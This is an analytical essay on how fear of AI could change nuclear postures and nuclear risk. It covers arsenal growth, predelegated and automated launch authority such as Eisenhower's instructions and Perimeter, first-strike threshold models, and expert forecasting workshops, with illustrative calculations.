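A rival can't tell whether new missiles are meant to survive an attack or to carry one out. In *China and Nuclear Weapons*, Talmadge (2019) judged that China was improving its arsenal largely to help it survive an attack, but found that the improvements were worrying Washington, which has long resisted accepting that each country is vulnerable to the other.

China's current arsenal gives the United States little reason to fear a first strike. Aiming two warheads at each of roughly 400 American silos would take 800 warheads, more than China has, and American submarines would still retaliate. If China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have enough to target the silos, but the submarines would still be able to retaliate. American planners could still respond to the larger arsenal because they want to be able to destroy the new missiles.

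Such a response can undo the benefit, but it requires more warheads. In the survival example, suppose that the attacker gets its 90% chance by aiming two warheads at each target. A third warhead per target would raise the chance to about 97%, and only nine or ten of the 300 would survive, no more than would have survived from the original force of 100. But the attacker would need 900 warheads instead of 200 if each of the 300 is a separate target. If the 300 warheads are on 100 missiles, 300 attacking warheads are enough. The attacker must therefore add far more warheads to keep up with a state that spreads its weapons out than with one that loads more warheads onto each missile.

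Building silos and warheads takes years, so a rival that misreads a build-up will probably respond by building more weapons, whereas one that misreads a sudden alert might fire. A build-up therefore raises the annual probability of nuclear use less than a change in readiness does, though the added risk can last for decades.

### The sign and size of the effect

Enlarging a small arsenal could raise or lower the annual probability of nuclear use. In the earlier example, a third state's launch on warning added 0.01 to 0.11 percentage points a year. If growth halved the chance that a small nuclear power adopted launch on warning, it would lower the annual probability by up to about 0.05 points, a tenth of the middle estimate of 0.5% for all nuclear use. Accidents would add almost nothing unless the state handled its weapons as carelessly as the United States did in the 1960s. The effect of the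 rival's response is hardest to measure, but the 2024 survey's corrected figure of about 1.16 for a world with many more warheads is a rough guide to the upper end. A reasonable range for the relative risk k is 0.9 to 1.15. China belongs in the upper half because it is pursuing launch on warning anyway.

Adding warheads to an already large arsenal is more likely to be harmful, but the effect is small. The United States already expects hundreds of warheads to survive on submarines, so having more would not make its leaders more willing to wait. The remaining effects are a slightly higher accident risk and any response from Russia and China, which suggest a k of 1.0 to 1.1.

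Both ranges are judgements, and they apply to any nuclear use. For a war that kills more than 10 million people, k should be higher. Rodriguez notes that if a country lost its secure retaliatory force, nuclear war might become more likely but have less room to escalate, because fewer weapons would be left to fire back. A build-up that protects that force would make war less likely but let it escalate further.

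## Predelegated and automated launch authority

A nuclear weapon should always fire when the leader orders it and never fire otherwise. Measures that help with one of these goals tend to hurt the other, which is known as the always/never problem. The table shows this trade-off with invented figures. Each officer carries out a valid order 90% of the time and launches wrongly in one crisis out of 1,000, and two officers make their mistakes independently.

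| Who can launch | Chance of launch when ordered | Chance of a wrong launch in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two officers, if both agree | 81% | 1 in a million |
| Two officers, either one alone | 99% | 1 in 500 |

A state that fears losing its leaders or its communications can predelegate launch authority or automate part of its retaliation to preserve its ability to retaliate. AI-assisted cyber attacks could add to that fear, although there is no public sign that any state has yet predelegated authority because of them.

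### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons to defend American airspace without a fresh order from him. In May 1957 he authorised broader instructions for other emergencies. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reproduces these instructions with related records. The heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic were among those authorised to retaliate if the Soviet Union launched missiles at the United States and nobody could reach the president. Their authority lasted only until they could contact him or his successor.

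The instructions also covered a "major assault" on large American forces abroad, and mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. If Soviet armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but NATO already planned to use nuclear weapons early in a major European war.

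Eisenhower tried to keep the delegation narrow. In June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody. He also tightened the wording so that no one would assume authority by accident or on bad information. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of the instructions to late 1959. In a version for one of these commanders, the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out a procedure for confirming that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened.

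Control over nuclear air-defence weapons was looser. Presidents were willing to allow almost automatic nuclear use against incoming bombers, according to the National Security Archive, and war plans called for thousands of air-defence weapons. Probably far more than six or seven people, therefore, could have fired a nuclear weapon without a new presidential order.

Parts of the instructions remain secret, apparently because the Defense Department objected in 2001 that some passages related to current war plans. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. It is not public whether any American commander holds such authority now.

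### The torpedo on B-59

When American forces hunted the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba in October 1962, physical control of a weapon mattered as much as formal authority. Podvig notes that crews took custody of naval nuclear weapons once these were on board, and that Soviet weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use.

Accounts of what happened differ. In Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio-intercept unit, recalls that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun. By Orlov's account, Savitsky ordered the officer responsible for the boat's one nuclear torpedo to make it ready. After talking to Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and to the deputy political officer, Savitsky decided to surface instead.

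Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced. He told the National Security Archive in 2012 that Savitsky mistook the behaviour of American ships and aircraft for an attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. By Ketov's account, Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

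Ketov was not on board, and Orlov did not witness what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public talk on the subject, in 1997, he avoided discussing the torpedo and his own part. He said that American aircraft had flown 20 to 30 metres above the tower and fired their cannon, and that a captain in that position might have dived by instinct, believing he was at war. Peace News compares Orlov's story with those of two other officers from the boat. In all three, Savitsky orders the torpedo prepared while the boat is submerged, then changes his mind. Peace News also reports that Savitsky needed the consent of the other two senior officers to fire.

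The accounts agree enough that Savitsky probably gave some order to prepare the torpedo, but it is unclear how close he came to firing it.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, so that it could still launch its missiles if it lost its leaders. The system included command missiles that could fly over the country and transmit the launch order straight to individual silos. According to Podvig, the leaders could send a preliminary command on warning of an attack. This command would also authorise a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone.

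Sources disagree about whether a person still had to decide at that point. Interviews with former Soviet officials in *The Dead Hand* (2009) raised the possibility that the system was fully automatic, but also doubts about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Podvig cites Soviet documents describing an automatic mode as a proposal from the 1980s. Under the proposal, Moscow would have switched this mode on during a period of threat and told its adversary it had done so, to discourage an attack on the leadership. The documents indicate that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated in this mode. The documents are better evidence than recollections, but Podvig also considers the reserve post's exact degree of autonomy unknown.

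Even a human operator could be a weak safeguard. Barrett describes an operator in a bunker who would know little beyond what the system displayed. In Barrett's fault tree, a mistaken launch requires a crisis, an activated system, an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow, a loss of communications at about the same time, and an operator who lets the launch proceed.

A meteor could supply the apparent explosion. About eight explode each year somewhere on Earth with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. The area within 100 kilometres of Moscow is about 0.006% of the Earth's surface, and the 2013 model had the United States and Russia in crisis for about 0.16% of the time. The chance of such an explosion near Moscow during a crisis is then

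8 × 0.00006 × 0.0016 ≈ 1 in 1.3 million a year

Communications would also have to fail, so meteors add almost nothing to the risk. A terrorist bomb or an attack by a third country is more worrying, because either could cause both the explosion and the communications failure. Barrett also warns that merely knowing an adversary has cyber weapons could make operators more likely to blame a lost connection on an American nuclear strike. Fear of AI-assisted hacking could have the same effect, even without any hacking.

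### A rate model for delegated authority

A simple model multiplies the number of people able to launch, N, by the chance that each does so wrongly in a crisis, q, and by the number of crises a year, c:

wrong launches a year = N × q × c

The table uses one crisis every 50 years, the frequency Hellman took from the Cuban case. The other inputs are illustrative, although seven commanders is about the number Eisenhower had in mind.

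| People able to launch | Annual risk if q is 1 in 10,000 | Annual risk if q is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0014% | 0.014% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

The last figure is lower than the 2% that simple multiplication gives because a single crisis could include several wrong launches and would still count as one crisis with nuclear use.

For comparison, the experts in the 2024 survey put the annual probability of all accidental and unauthorised use at 0.18%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%. Delegating to seven trustworthy commanders would barely change the experts' total, but delegating to 100 field units could double it.

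History provides little evidence about q, but it makes very high values unlikely. Suppose 1,000 people on the two sides could have fired a nuclear weapon during the Cuban crisis. If q had been 1 in 1,000, the chance that none of them fired would have been 37%. If q had been 1 in 100, that chance would have been about 1 in 23,000. An estimate of q based on the mistaken Soviet alert order of the 1970s, which one of about 30 command centres obeyed, would be too high, because going on alert is a much smaller step than launching.

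The model also gives every wrong launch the same weight, even though a faulty automatic system could launch much of a country's arsenal and a submarine captain can fire only the weapons on his boat.

### When a second person helps

Requiring two people to agree reduces the risk enormously if their errors are independent. With 100 units and a q of 1 in 1,000, the annual risk falls from 0.2% to 0.0002%. But if the second person goes along with the first person's mistake 30% of the time, the risk is

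100 × 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.06% a year

which is 300 times the independent figure.

A second officer would often make the same mistake as the first. Two officers in the same bunker see the same screen, have had the same training and lose contact with headquarters at the same moment, and one usually outranks the other. A second person is good protection against an officer who wants to start a war or has a breakdown, since a colleague is unlikely to be in the same state. The protection is much weaker when both believe that an attack is under way.

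If Ketov's account of B-59 is right, Arkhipov helped because he had information Savitsky lacked. He was still on the tower and could see the American signals after Savitsky had turned to go below. Requiring agreement from someone in another place, with separate sources of information, should therefore reduce the risk more than adding a second person to the same room. It would also make retaliation less certain, because an attack could prevent a launch by cutting the connection between the two people.

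### Relief from an uncertain warning

Delegation can also make a mistaken launch less likely because it lets leaders wait out a doubtful warning, as a force that can survive an attack does. Barrett suggests that Perimeter's most important audience may have been Soviet generals, who might accept it as an alternative to striking first or launching on warning. This would explain why Moscow kept the system secret, even though a secret system could not deter the United States. The National Security Archive likewise concludes that American presidents predelegated authority partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange.

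If a third country gave launch authority to seven commanders with a q of 1 in 1,000, the annual probability of nuclear use would rise by 0.014 percentage points. The earlier estimates for launch on warning were 0.11 points using the experts' figures and 0.01 using the superforecasters'. Replacing launch on warning with this delegation would therefore greatly reduce the risk on the experts' figures and slightly raise it on the superforecasters'. Delegating to 100 field units would add more risk than launch on warning on either set of figures.

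However, a state might predelegate authority and still keep the option of launching under attack, as the United States did. Eisenhower also permitted commanders to answer a conventional assault with nuclear weapons, which did nothing to relieve pressure from false alarms and gave them a way to start a nuclear war.

A reasonable range for the relative risk k is 0.9 to 1.05 for a state that delegates launch authority only to a few senior commanders, and 1.0 to 1.4 for a state that delegates it to about 100 field units. The low end of the first range assumes that delegation halves the chance of adopting launch on warning. Both ranges are judgements about the risk of any nuclear use, relative to the middle estimate of 0.5% a year.

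### Automation as a threat

A state might also automate launches to frighten an opponent. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite retaliation. Automation could make them more believable by limiting the state's ability to back down, much as a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other driver to swerve. Predelegation limits that ability only partly, since an officer still has to choose to launch. A computer would carry out the threat despite the risk of retaliation unless someone had programmed it to take that risk into account.

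Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version the warning was vague. In another, Putin threatened that he would himself decide to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In a third, he warned that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected their use.

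Everyone saw the vague version first. Members of the public then saw one of the two explicit threats, and members of parliament (MPs) saw both in random order. The second public survey was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The table compares the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin.

| Measure | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
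|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Making the threat explicit raised the perceived chance of nuclear use more clearly than automating it did. In the first survey, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon was 35% after the vague warning and 56% after an explicit threat. MPs put the chance of use at 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% after a threat that left the decision to Putin and 39% after one that left it to a computer.

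Oddly, automation made MPs more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less certain how likely a machine was to launch, or thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Either could be true, but the study had 117 respondents and measured several outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

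The experiments also skipped the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing others that the system is on. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. In reality, a government would be reluctant to reveal its code and would have a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a threat need not be fully believed to work, and that a leader who is losing a war or distrusts the army might seem willing to automate. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and think most leaders are unlikely to take such an extreme step.

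A threat that deters more often can still make nuclear use more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that if Putin kept the launch decision, NATO would cross the line half the time and he would launch after 10% of crossings. The chance of nuclear use would be 5%. Suppose an automated threat cuts the chance of crossing by the MPs' nine points, to 41%, but the machine launches after 90% of crossings. The chance of nuclear use would rise to about 37%, not counting launches caused by false detections.

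Only some reasons for automating launches would count as fear of AI. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that a state might do so because it fears an attack on its leaders, or because AI is making conventional war so fast that the state could lose before responding. Those motives could qualify, but a state that automates its launches to seize territory would not be acting out of fear of its opponent's AI.

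### Commitments to human control

China, France, Britain and the United States have each made policy commitments to limit AI or automation in nuclear command. The American and Chinese presidents also reached an informal understanding in 2024 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the commitments nor the understanding is legally binding. Schwartz and Horowitz do not list Russia, which inherited Perimeter, among the states that have made commitments. They favour a treaty against automated launch but concede that checking compliance might be impossible.

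These commitments to keep a human in control concern machines, so they do not restrict predelegation to people. Perimeter could satisfy them with an officer in the bunker, even if the officer had almost no independent information.

They also do not settle how far a leader may rely on AI to interpret events. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions whether human control means much when people depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to check them. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data. A president could rely on that analysis and still make every launch decision.

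A ban on all AI in warning systems would also rule out uses that might reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software intended to remove false missile tracks and ways that AI could spot a faulty sensor. But software can recognise a launch more easily than it can judge whether the launch is an attack, because that judgement depends on politics as well as sensor data.

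The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent reviews of how its systems, including those that use AI, could fail. A review of delegated authority could check whether that authority ends once contact with the leader returns, and whether the people who must agree to a launch have separate information. Schwartz and Horowitz put more weight on forces and communications that can survive an attack, because a state that has them is less likely to want automatic retaliation.

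## Deliberate first use

Even without a false alarm, leaders can decide to use nuclear weapons first because they expect an attack and think waiting would be worse. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how each side's fear can grow because it knows the other side is afraid too. Schelling asked whether two rational players who understood this could still end up in a war that neither wanted.

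### When striking looks better than waiting

Let A be the loss from striking first and B the loss from being struck first, each compared with having no nuclear war. Let q be a leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack. Striking costs A, while waiting has an expected cost of q × B, so striking looks better when

q > A / B

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". Suppose, with invented figures, that being struck first would mean a loss of 100. If the enemy could retaliate with nearly everything it has, striking first might mean a loss of 95, and a leader would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack before striking. If AI helped the side striking first destroy enough enemy weapons to cut that loss to 50, the threshold would fall to 50%. If striking first saved nothing, both losses would be 100, and even certainty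 of an attack would give no reason to strike.

The threshold also depends on what happens if nobody uses nuclear weapons. A state losing a conventional war compares a nuclear strike with defeat, so A and B both shrink by the harm that defeat would cause. The table uses an assumed value of 40 for this harm.

| Loss from striking first | Threshold if the alternative is peace | Threshold if the alternative is defeat |
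|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95/100 = 0.95 | 55/60 = 0.92 |
| 50 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 10/60 = 0.17 |

Defeat hardly matters to a leader who expects full retaliation. A leader who expects to destroy half of the enemy's weapons would give it great weight, and would prefer to strike even with no fear of attack if the harm from defeat exceeded 50.

When the threshold is low, weak evidence can be enough to trigger a strike. Suppose a leader puts the chance of attack at 1% and then receives intelligence that is 200 times as likely to appear if the enemy is preparing an attack as if it is not. The chance rises to about 67%, which is above a threshold of 50% but far below one of 95%. Ellsberg worried that at a low threshold, a strike could look rational after the kind of ambiguous signal that any warning system occasionally produces.

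### How fear can feed on itself

Suppose two governments each see a 1% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. If each knows that the other's threshold is 50%, neither expects the other to strike out of fear, and each still sees a 1% chance of attack.

Now suppose that neither knows the other's threshold. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that it is below 0.01, and a further 20% chance that it is between 0.01 and 0.10. A rival with a threshold below 0.01 would strike because of the original 1% risk, so the chance of attack rises to

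1% + 99% × 10% ≈ 11%

But 11% is enough to make a rival with a threshold below 0.10 strike as well, which raises the chance to about 31%. Neither government has acted in the meantime, so the increase comes entirely from their reasoning about each other.

This spiral can occur only if thresholds are below 0.10, which would mean that striking first was less than a tenth as bad as being struck. Ellsberg noted that the interaction matters most when both sides' thresholds are low. Low thresholds on both sides are hard to imagine between the United States and either Russia or China while American submarines can survive an attack. AI might lower the American threshold, but the other side would still expect devastating retaliation.

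### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the choice as strike now or wait for good, but a leader can usually wait a little longer and learn something. Suppose A is 50, B is 100 and q is 60%, so the formula favours striking. If there is only a 5% chance that the attack will come in the next hour, and the leader will know the enemy's intentions by the end of it, the expected cost of waiting that hour is

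5% × 100 + 55% × 50 = 32.5

This is well below the 50 that striking now would cost. Any posture that forces an immediate decision takes this option away.

A leader can also use the time to bargain, perhaps by offering a concession or standing down some forces so the enemy has less to fear. Moral restraint can rule out a strike. If a leader counted killing millions of people as a further loss of 60, A would rise from 50 to 110 and the threshold would exceed 1.

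Nobody knows A or B precisely. An attacker relying on untested AI to find missiles might think A is equally likely to be 50 or 95. A leader who averaged the two would have a threshold of about 0.73, while one who listened only to the most confident adviser would have a threshold of 0.5. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980; first published 1960) observes that a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room and which studies happen to be finished.

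Baum and colleagues treat both a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons and the threshold at which it would act as uncertain. In their model, the chance of war at any moment is the chance that the inclination exceeds the threshold. A small average change in posture could therefore matter if it made extreme cases more likely.

### The side that fears AI and the side that seems to lead

Suppose the United States had AI that could find most of China's missiles. Fewer weapons would hit the United States after an American first strike, so the American threshold would fall. China's threshold would change much less, because American submarines could still retaliate after a Chinese first strike. But Chinese leaders might consider an attack worse if they could not retaliate. If that raised B from 100 to 120 while A stayed at 95, China's threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.79.

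A state's vulnerability therefore mainly lowers its enemy's threshold. The vulnerable state has more reason to expect an attack, but even if its estimate of q rose from 1% to 10% in a crisis, an all-out first strike would still make no sense.

Limited use is more plausible. If conventional attacks were destroying China's missile force, its leaders might explode one weapon over the sea in the hope that the United States would stop. Schelling calls such behaviour brinkmanship, the deliberate creation of a risk of war that neither side fully controls. To create this risk, a government has to do something that makes the situation harder to control. Just announcing that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today wouldn't be enough. Putting missiles on alert would, so a frightened state might raise its alert level partly to bargain.

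Mistaken beliefs about AI would affect the two sides differently. If China overestimated American AI, it would fear attack more, but the United States would be no more willing to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat a disarming attack even by a state with superintelligent AI. If he is right, an American government that overestimated American AI would be more dangerous than a Chinese government that did, because the American government would wrongly think it could attack safely.

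### How changes in posture move the threshold

Each change a frightened state might make can deter its rival or alarm it, depending on the details.

| Change | Makes the rival less likely to strike if | Makes the rival more likely to strike if |
|---|---|---|
| Higher alert | More missiles can escape an attack | Preparations look like the start of an attack |
| Larger forces | The new weapons are hard to destroy | They are easy to destroy but can destroy the rival's weapons |
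| Predelegation | The rival knows that killing the leader would not prevent retaliation | The rival fears that a commander will fire first |

Ellsberg uses a proposal to place exposed, slow-firing American missiles in Europe to illustrate the problem. The Soviet Union could have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to the damage it would suffer if it struck first (A). But they would have greatly increased the damage it would suffer if the United States struck first (B). If A stayed at 90 and B rose from 100 to 130, the Soviet threshold would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.69. The missiles would also have lowered the American threshold, giving the Soviet Union more reason to fear an American strike.

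China's new silos are also vulnerable to attack, so their effect on the American threshold for first use depends largely on whether China would launch the missiles in them on warning. If it would not, those missiles will more closely resemble the ones in Ellsberg's example once China has enough warheads to threaten American silos.

Ellsberg preferred forces that could survive an attack without making a first strike much more effective, such as submarines, hardened or mobile missiles, and bombers on airborne alert. Airborne alert led to serious accidents, so a measure that makes a deliberate attack less likely can also increase the risk of an accident.

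More missiles can sometimes make a first strike harder, and Schelling noticed that this can reverse the usual case for low limits on their number. Suppose two states have 50 missiles each, and each missile fired has an 80% chance of destroying one of the other side's. An attacker that fired all 50 would leave 10 survivors, but if it had hidden another 50 and fired those too, it would leave only two. If each side had 500, firing 50 hidden missiles as well would reduce the survivors only from 100 to 92. Higher limits would therefore make cheating less rewarding, although a war between the larger forces could be far worse.

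Predelegation probably makes deliberate attack less likely if the rival knows about it. In the example above, suppose delegation raised the attacker's expected loss from 50 to 80, because killing the leader would no longer prevent retaliation. The threshold would then rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The attacker might also think the chance of some commander firing first had risen from 1% to 2%, but both are far below either threshold.

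### Attacks on a rival's AI programme

A state might also go to war to stop a rival's AI programme before it produced a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues discuss cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, but doubt that states would take such a risk. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think war would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or if the race worsened a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

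The estimate excludes such a war because it could happen even if no state changed its nuclear posture. But if a state raised its nuclear alert level because it expected an attack on its data centres, the risk from the higher alert would count, provided that the state's fear was partly about its rival's AI.

### The Carnegie workshops

The Carnegie Endowment tried to measure the risk of escalation at three workshops in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, among them nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. One workshop considered crises between the United States and North Korea, another considered Russia, and the last considered China. Each used four scenarios set in 2029 in which 25 people had already died. Participants estimated the chances of moving between six thresholds:

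- the initial crisis;
- 100 additional deaths;
- a nuclear alert by the American adversary;
- nuclear use by the adversary in the region;
- nuclear use by the United States;
- nuclear use by the adversary against a US state.

Many participants expected that any nuclear alert by an adversary would come early. Their estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that, if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before 100 people had died. They disagreed far more about what would follow. Their estimates for any single step, including the one from an alert to nuclear use, typically spanned many orders of magnitude, so a median would be of little use for estimating the risk.

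For one scenario involving China, estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on a US state ranged from about 9% to less than one in 10²⁰. The people who gave the lowest figures probably meant "never". But ordinary disagreements can also produce huge gaps when people multiply the probabilities of several steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets one in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while someone who gives each step 1% gets one in 10 billion.

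Participants disagreed about the most likely path to nuclear war. They named at least five different paths for every scenario, yet assuming the war reached a US state, each person on average gave their own choice a 70% to 75% chance. They also disagreed about whether the original dispute would still matter once someone had used a nuclear weapon. About half gave answers that implied the same view across all four scenarios of whether escalation could be controlled, and the rest changed their view with the scenario. Professional background did not explain the differences.

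Participants disagreed about some questions that bear directly on fear of AI, including how far an adversary's worries about the survival of its forces would push it to use nuclear weapons first, and whether a conventional attack on those forces could lead it to strike a US state. They mostly agreed that first use would probably be a test or a demonstration. Carnegie counted any explosion outside a country's own territory as nuclear use, so its results include some tests that the estimate here leaves out.

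The probabilities also apply only once a deadly crisis has begun. Turning them into annual rates would require an estimate of how often such crises happen, which the workshops did not produce.

### Alerts that predict war without causing it

Carnegie recommends doing more to prevent early alerts, partly because governments understand them better than the later stages of escalation. Preventing alerts would help only if the alerts themselves contribute to nuclear use. Participants thought an adversary might alert its forces to coerce its opponent, impress people at home, practise, divide the United States from its allies, or protect weapons that seemed to be in danger. In most of these cases, the crisis that led to the alert could lead to nuclear use even without the alert.

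An invented example shows how misleading the correlation between alerts and nuclear use could be. Suppose a serious crisis has a 10% chance of occurring in a given period, and 10% of crises end in nuclear use whether or not anyone raises an alert. Half of crises bring an alert. When there is no crisis, the chance of an alert is 1% and the chance of nuclear use is 0.1%. The chance of nuclear use is then about 8.5% in periods with an alert and 0.6% in periods without one, a ratio of about 14, even though alerts have no effect on nuclear use in this example.

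*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) has a similar problem. It combined estimates from 20 experts and forecasters of the chance of a nuclear exchange before 2030. The combined estimate was 1.3% overall, 3.4% if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific, and 1.1% if it did not. Deployment may not cause all of this threefold difference. The United States would be most likely to deploy weapons there during a crisis, so forecasters asked about deployment may have been imagining a world that was already more dangerous.

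The structure of the model hides this, because regional crises affect the risk only by changing the chance of deployment. If China took control of Taiwan by force, the chance of deployment would be 38%, which gives

0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1% ≈ 2.0%

This is the published figure for that scenario. If the United States deployed no nuclear weapons, the modelled risk would be 1.1% even after a successful invasion, which is hard to believe. In the model, nearly all the danger of a war over Taiwan therefore comes from American nuclear deployments. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only one route to escalation and consider it an open question whether deployments deter attacks or make them more likely.

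Their result for Chinese posture is much smaller. If China gave up its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, the risk would rise from 1.2% to 1.3%. This increase comes only through American deployments, so it leaves out any direct effect of the Chinese policy change.

### Whether more certain retaliation prevents attacks

Supporters of higher alert, larger forces and predelegation argue that these measures prevent deliberate attacks by making retaliation more certain. Ellsberg's analysis partly supports them. Even if nobody is close to ordering a first strike, making its consequences worse for the attacker helps deterrence hold when estimates are mistaken or circumstances change suddenly. He also expected leaders with more to lose from war to take more care over false alarms and hasty decisions.

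The benefit could be large if AI had really exposed a state's forces. In the earlier example of a leader losing a conventional war, raising the loss from a first strike from 50 to 80 would raise the threshold from 0.17 to 0.67. A leader who might have attacked after a moderately worrying report would then need strong evidence.

However, more certain retaliation by a state deters only its rival from striking first. Much of the first use that the Carnegie participants imagined would come from America's adversary, and a better Chinese or North Korean second-strike force would not prevent that. It might reduce the pressure on such a state to use its weapons before losing them, but a state losing a conventional war would still have a reason to threaten escalation. The benefit is also small if the rival was already deterred.

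The experts in the 2024 survey thought the risk of a nuclear catastrophe was spread fairly evenly over five regional conflicts, including the one between the United States and China. If deliberate use follows the same pattern, that conflict accounts for about a fifth of it. A Chinese posture that halved the risk of deliberate use in that conflict would lower the worldwide risk of deliberate use by a tenth, and one that doubled it would raise the worldwide risk by a fifth, giving a relative risk of 0.9 to 1.2. At the experts' rate of 0.18% a year, the change would be between −0.02 and +0.04 percentage points, and at the superforecasters' 0.09% it would be half as large.

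The halving and doubling are judgements, since no forecast isolates the effect of posture. The lower half of the range is more plausible if AI has actually made China's forces vulnerable, because the new posture then removes a real temptation to attack them. If China mistakenly believes its forces are vulnerable, the new posture prevents few attacks and still alarms the United States, so the upper half is more likely.

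## How much of the risk to attribute to fear of AI

There appears to be no published estimate of how much fear of AI adds to nuclear risk by changing nuclear posture. The closest is an informal guess that AI-linked risks might account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years. The person who made this guess called it weak and said they had no great basis for putting numbers on the question. It also covers every way AI could contribute to nuclear war, including wars fought to stop a rival's AI programme, so posture changes might be only a small part of it.

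A similarly informal argument concerns a period in which AI takes over most scientific research and speeds it up enormously. Such a period would upset the conditions that have kept the peace so far, and at first sight the risk of nuclear war might be as likely to fall tenfold as to rise tenfold. The average of those two outcomes is a multiplier of

(0.1 + 10) / 2 ≈ 5

which gives an attributable share of about 80%. Someone who accepted these odds would expect AI to cause most of the risk in that period while also thinking it had an even chance of making the world much safer. But the tenfold figures were only illustrations, and the argument is mainly about states that cannot trust a rival with a growing lead, whatever their nuclear posture.

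### Estimates of related quantities

*Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The 34 forecasters who answered put the chance that deterrence would no longer hold at 30%. That figure can't be converted into a probability of nuclear use or of posture changes driven by fear of AI, because deterrence could fail without anyone using a nuclear weapon, and frightened states could change their posture while deterrence still held.

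The most detailed calculation deals with the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help a country build a bomb in secret and those that help others detect it. They assume that some country makes a secret attempt about once every 20 years. The expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is 0.17 if AI progress levels off, 0.26 if it continues steadily and 0.40 if the relevant capabilities double every seven months. The 0.40 rises to 1.44 if more countries also try because concealment is far ahead of detection. The model doesn't include the posture of existing nuclear states or the chance that anyone uses a weapon.

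*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for a nuclear first strike, mainly as a contrast with a race to AGI in which the loser has no way to retaliate. The smallest prize that would make a strike worthwhile is

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

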